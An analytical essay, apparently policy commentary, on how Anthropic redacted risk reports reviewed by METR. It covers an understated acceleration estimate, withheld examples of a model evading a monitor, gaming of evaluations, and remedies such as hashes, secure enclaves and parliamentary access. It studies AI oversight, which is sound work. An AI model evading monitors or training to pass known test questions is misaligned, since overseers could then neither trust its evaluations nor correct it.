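The gap between Anthropic's public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", and its less certain private estimate is harder to excuse. METR calculated from figures in the private version of the August risk report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

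Anthropic's public sentence was accurate, since the central estimate was below two. But most readers would take "not yet" to mean that the company was some distance away, and its own staff weren't sure of that.

Protecting trade secrets can't explain why the company wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" rather than "roughly two, and possibly more", because neither phrase describes a method that would help a rival. A company that withholds the evidence for an estimate should at least say publicly how uncertain the estimate is, especially when it may already have crossed its own early-warning threshold, as METR judged in this case.

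### The examples missing from the risk report

METR's October review of the same risk report concerned misalignment. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause one, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

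Part of this criticism came from examples that Anthropic included in the internal version but withheld from the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider with only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic may have had a decent safety reason to withhold the examples. A detailed account of how a model evaded a monitor could help an attacker do the same, and later models might learn the method from their training data. But the number of misses and a general description of them would carry much less of that risk, and readers needed to know that the omitted examples were worse than the rest. They learned this only because METR had read both versions and Anthropic, which could have vetoed the review, let METR say so.

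### Saying what is missing

The easiest remedy is to describe each gap. METR's table does this for a whole assessment, and Anthropic promises in its policy to acknowledge each redaction in its risk reports. A good description would also give the reason for the gap, whether the conclusion depends on the missing part, and whether that part makes things look better or worse.

Companies seldom disclose the last item, how the withheld material would change a reader's opinion, though it is the most useful. A company could write, "We removed two examples, and they would lower your opinion of our monitoring," without helping an attacker. Without such a statement, suspicious readers will assume the worst about every omission and trusting readers will ignore them all. Both will sometimes be wrong, as the Mythos Preview and monitoring cases show.

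Even a description of the redacted material can be sensitive, as METR found. If a report said that the company had redacted "the effect of the new memory design on training costs", competitors would learn that the company had a new memory design. In such cases, somebody else has to read the full text.

### A second reader

Outside reviewers already do this for some of Anthropic's reports. METR (2026) received an unredacted version of the company's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, and included a synopsis of the public version's redactions in its March review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five passages that were missing from the public text. METR had read them but didn't judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold them, so the public had no independent assessment of that decision.

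A second reader can also find ordinary mistakes. METR (2026) found one in its May review of another report, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". METR also objected to the survey's small sample and its framing. It agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone.

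METR conducted all of these reviews. Having a second organisation review the same evidence would show how much the conclusions depend on the reviewer. This matters especially for the November assessment, because METR's team wasn't unanimous and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Sharing the passages with more readers also creates more places from which they could be stolen. METR (2026) reports that two months before the probing of its systems in May, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. METR treated both incidents as near-misses and has since spent more on security. A company could reduce the risk by letting a second reviewer study the passages on its premises, without taking copies.

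### Waiting

A company could also publish the redacted passages later. This suits commercial secrets well, because they lose value as rivals make their own discoveries. If progress is now about twice as fast as it was, a training method presumably needs protecting for about half as long. A redaction on commercial grounds could lapse after a year unless the company gave a specific reason to extend it.

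Delaying publication does little to protect against real information hazards. A recipe for a pathogen will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is now, and a jailbreak stays dangerous for as long as any model in use is vulnerable to it.

Delayed release also makes the evidence less useful to the public. Evidence about the speed of AI research in October 2026 is most useful to people deciding on rules in 2027. By 2028, its main readers may be historians. Delayed release therefore works better as a check on honesty than as a way to inform decisions. A company that knows its redacted passages will be published in a year has a reason to describe them accurately now.

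### Commitments and sealed computers

That check requires proof that nobody has edited the redacted passages in the meantime, which a cryptographic commitment can provide. The company publishes a hash of the full report, as Anthropic does for software flaws it hasn't revealed, and anyone can later confirm that the released text matches. If the company hashes each redacted passage separately, it can reveal one without revealing the others.

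A hash alone does not protect a short secret. Suppose Anthropic had published a hash of the figure 1.97 alone. A rival could hash each of the 201 values from 1.00 to 3.00 and find the match at once. The usual solution is to add a long random string to the figure before hashing it, and to reveal the string only when revealing the figure.

A commitment can show that the text hasn't changed, but it can't show that the text was true or force the developer to reveal anything. Making one takes almost no effort, though, so a developer that expects to be vindicated has little reason to refuse.

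More ambitious techniques let an outsider test hidden data without seeing it. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. A developer could load its 100 transcripts into one, an evaluator could load a program that counts hidden failures, and only the count, 3, would come out. Neither side would see what the other had loaded.

Bucknall and colleagues call this two-sided need a mutual privacy problem. It arises when the evaluator needs some of the developer's private information and the developer needs some of the evaluator's. They argue that current arrangements neglect the evaluator's side. An evaluator that runs its tests through a developer's own systems can't be sure that the developer isn't recording them, and a developer that has the questions can train a model to pass.

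Enclaves leave some problems unsolved. The developer might load only 100 well-behaved transcripts out of 200. The evaluator can also learn too much by combining answers. If it counts the failures in all 100 transcripts and then in the first 99, it can work out whether the last one contains a failure. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on which questions the evaluator may ask, which rules out much of the open-ended reading that lets investigators discover things they weren't looking for. Similarly, Bucknall and colleagues argue that checking whether a training dataset contains a given item may be enough to spot a copyright violation, but probably isn't enough for a broad search for harmful content.

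Another technique, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove that a calculation on hidden data gives a certain result. Proving things about a huge model still takes a great deal of computation, but a trend in an internal metric may come from a small table of dates and numbers. Anthropic could commit to such a table, keep it secret, and prove that the published trend follows from it. Readers would then know that the arithmetic was right, but not whether the numbers were genuine or what they implied about the future. Most of the disagreement over METR's evidence is about what it implies, which cryptography can't settle.

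### Who should decide

There are good reasons to let the company propose redactions. It knows best what its rivals lack, and it can see how harmless-looking facts combine. For example, a competitor could use a published budget and a published headcount to work out how much computing power each researcher uses. The company also has promises to customers to keep, and it bears the loss if a secret gets out. These are weaker reasons to let it make the final decision, because it could also use redactions to hide embarrassing information.

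An evaluator knows which evidence its conclusions depend on and has no trade secrets in the report to protect. METR would probably have published more than Anthropic allowed. But an evaluator is unelected, may underestimate how valuable a detail is to a competitor, and may not argue hard over a particular passage because it depends on the company for future access.

A public body can weigh the company's interest against everyone else's, and voters can hold it to account, at least indirectly. The AI Security Institute has shown that such a body can handle a dangerous result sensibly. But governments leak, and officials may keep something secret to spare themselves embarrassment. A body that depends on voluntary cooperation also sees only what companies submit. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September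 to give the institute its latest model for testing.

On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on December 4. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, gave the same commercial reason as before and acknowledged, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

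Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking to receive the report in confidence by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercial material, but not for withholding it from a committee whose job is to scrutinise AI developers. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were "prioritising competition with their peers over public safety".

Byrne's argument is stronger, because White explained only why competitors shouldn't see the evidence, and a confidential copy wouldn't go to them. Anthropic could reasonably object that a parliamentary committee isn't set up to guard such valuable secrets, but it could let a few members and an expert adviser read the report in a secure room. Commons committees may formally order people to produce documents, but they have little practical means of enforcing an order, especially against an American company.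 The US Congress is better placed to enforce one, and Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

Under a fair procedure, the company would propose each redaction and give its reason, and the evaluator would state publicly how the redaction affected its conclusions. If they disagreed, a public body with secure facilities and technical staff would read the passage and decide, within weeks, how much detail to release. If the passage posed a real danger to the public, for example by revealing a working jailbreak, the body should lean towards secrecy. If the reason was commercial, the company should have to show that a rival would gain something substantial from that particular passage, and that vaguer wording would not prevent this.
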